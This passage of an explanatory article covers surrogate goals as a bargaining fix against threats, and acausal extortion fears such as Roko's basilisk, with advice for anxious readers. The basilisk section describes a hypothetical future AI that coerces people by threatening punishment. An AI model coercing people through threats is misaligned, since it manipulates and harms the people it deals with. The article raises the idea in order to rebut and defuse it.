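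The group studies "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. One example is a surrogate goal, which gives threateners something less harmful to target. Suppose the researcher in the blackmail case can threaten to burn $149 million of their own money, and the agent treats this threat exactly as it would treat the threat to release the virus. The researcher would prefer the new threat because it costs $1 million less to carry out. The new threat is profitable when the chance of payment is above 59.8 percent instead of 60 percent, so the researcher's incentives hardly change. If the agent refuses and the researcher carries out the threat, the market doesn't crash.

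Adopting a surrogate goal could limit the damage when a policy of refusal fails, but it requires more of a weak agent. The agent must know roughly how much the threatener would lose from each threat, and the threatener must believe that the agent will respond to threats against the surrogate goal as it would have to threats against its original goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that agents may make larger demands if they expect conflict to be less harmful. A surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments.

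### Worries about acausal extortion

Some people worry that a distant or future agent might punish them for failing to do what it wants. In the best-known version, Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help create it.

The usual reply is that a person who imagines a powerful AI is nowhere near able to model it in enough detail to tell whether it would carry out a threat. The AI therefore has little to gain by carrying it out, and would prefer that the person believe the threat without it having to use resources to punish them. Even if a tiny chance of influencing the person made punishment seem worthwhile, they could remove that incentive by refusing to be influenced.

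Critch doesn't believe that acausal trade involves any powerful, dangerous ideas that stand up to careful reasoning. In the essay on acausal norms, Critch attributes the distress some people feel about the subject mainly to how others have presented it. Critch also says that focusing on worst-case trades is a poor way to make good ones, and suggests thinking about widely shared norms instead.

Looking for an answer to every possible scenario can make an anxious person more anxious. Getting enough sleep and exercise, spending time with friends and thinking about something else usually help more. If the worry persists, a therapist may help. Many people take the idea of acausal trade seriously without being troubled by it.

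Some people still consider the theoretical question open. Some who agree that extortion between humans and AIs probably wouldn't work still worry that much more capable agents might model each other well enough to make effective threats. Others are not persuaded by Critch's argument that acausal dealings would be fairly normal. Also, no complete formal theory implies a policy of refusing threats. When a reader asked Samin for one, another commenter recalled Yudkowsky calling it an open problem. These doubts mainly concern agents that can model one another in detail, which no human can do with a distant superintelligence.
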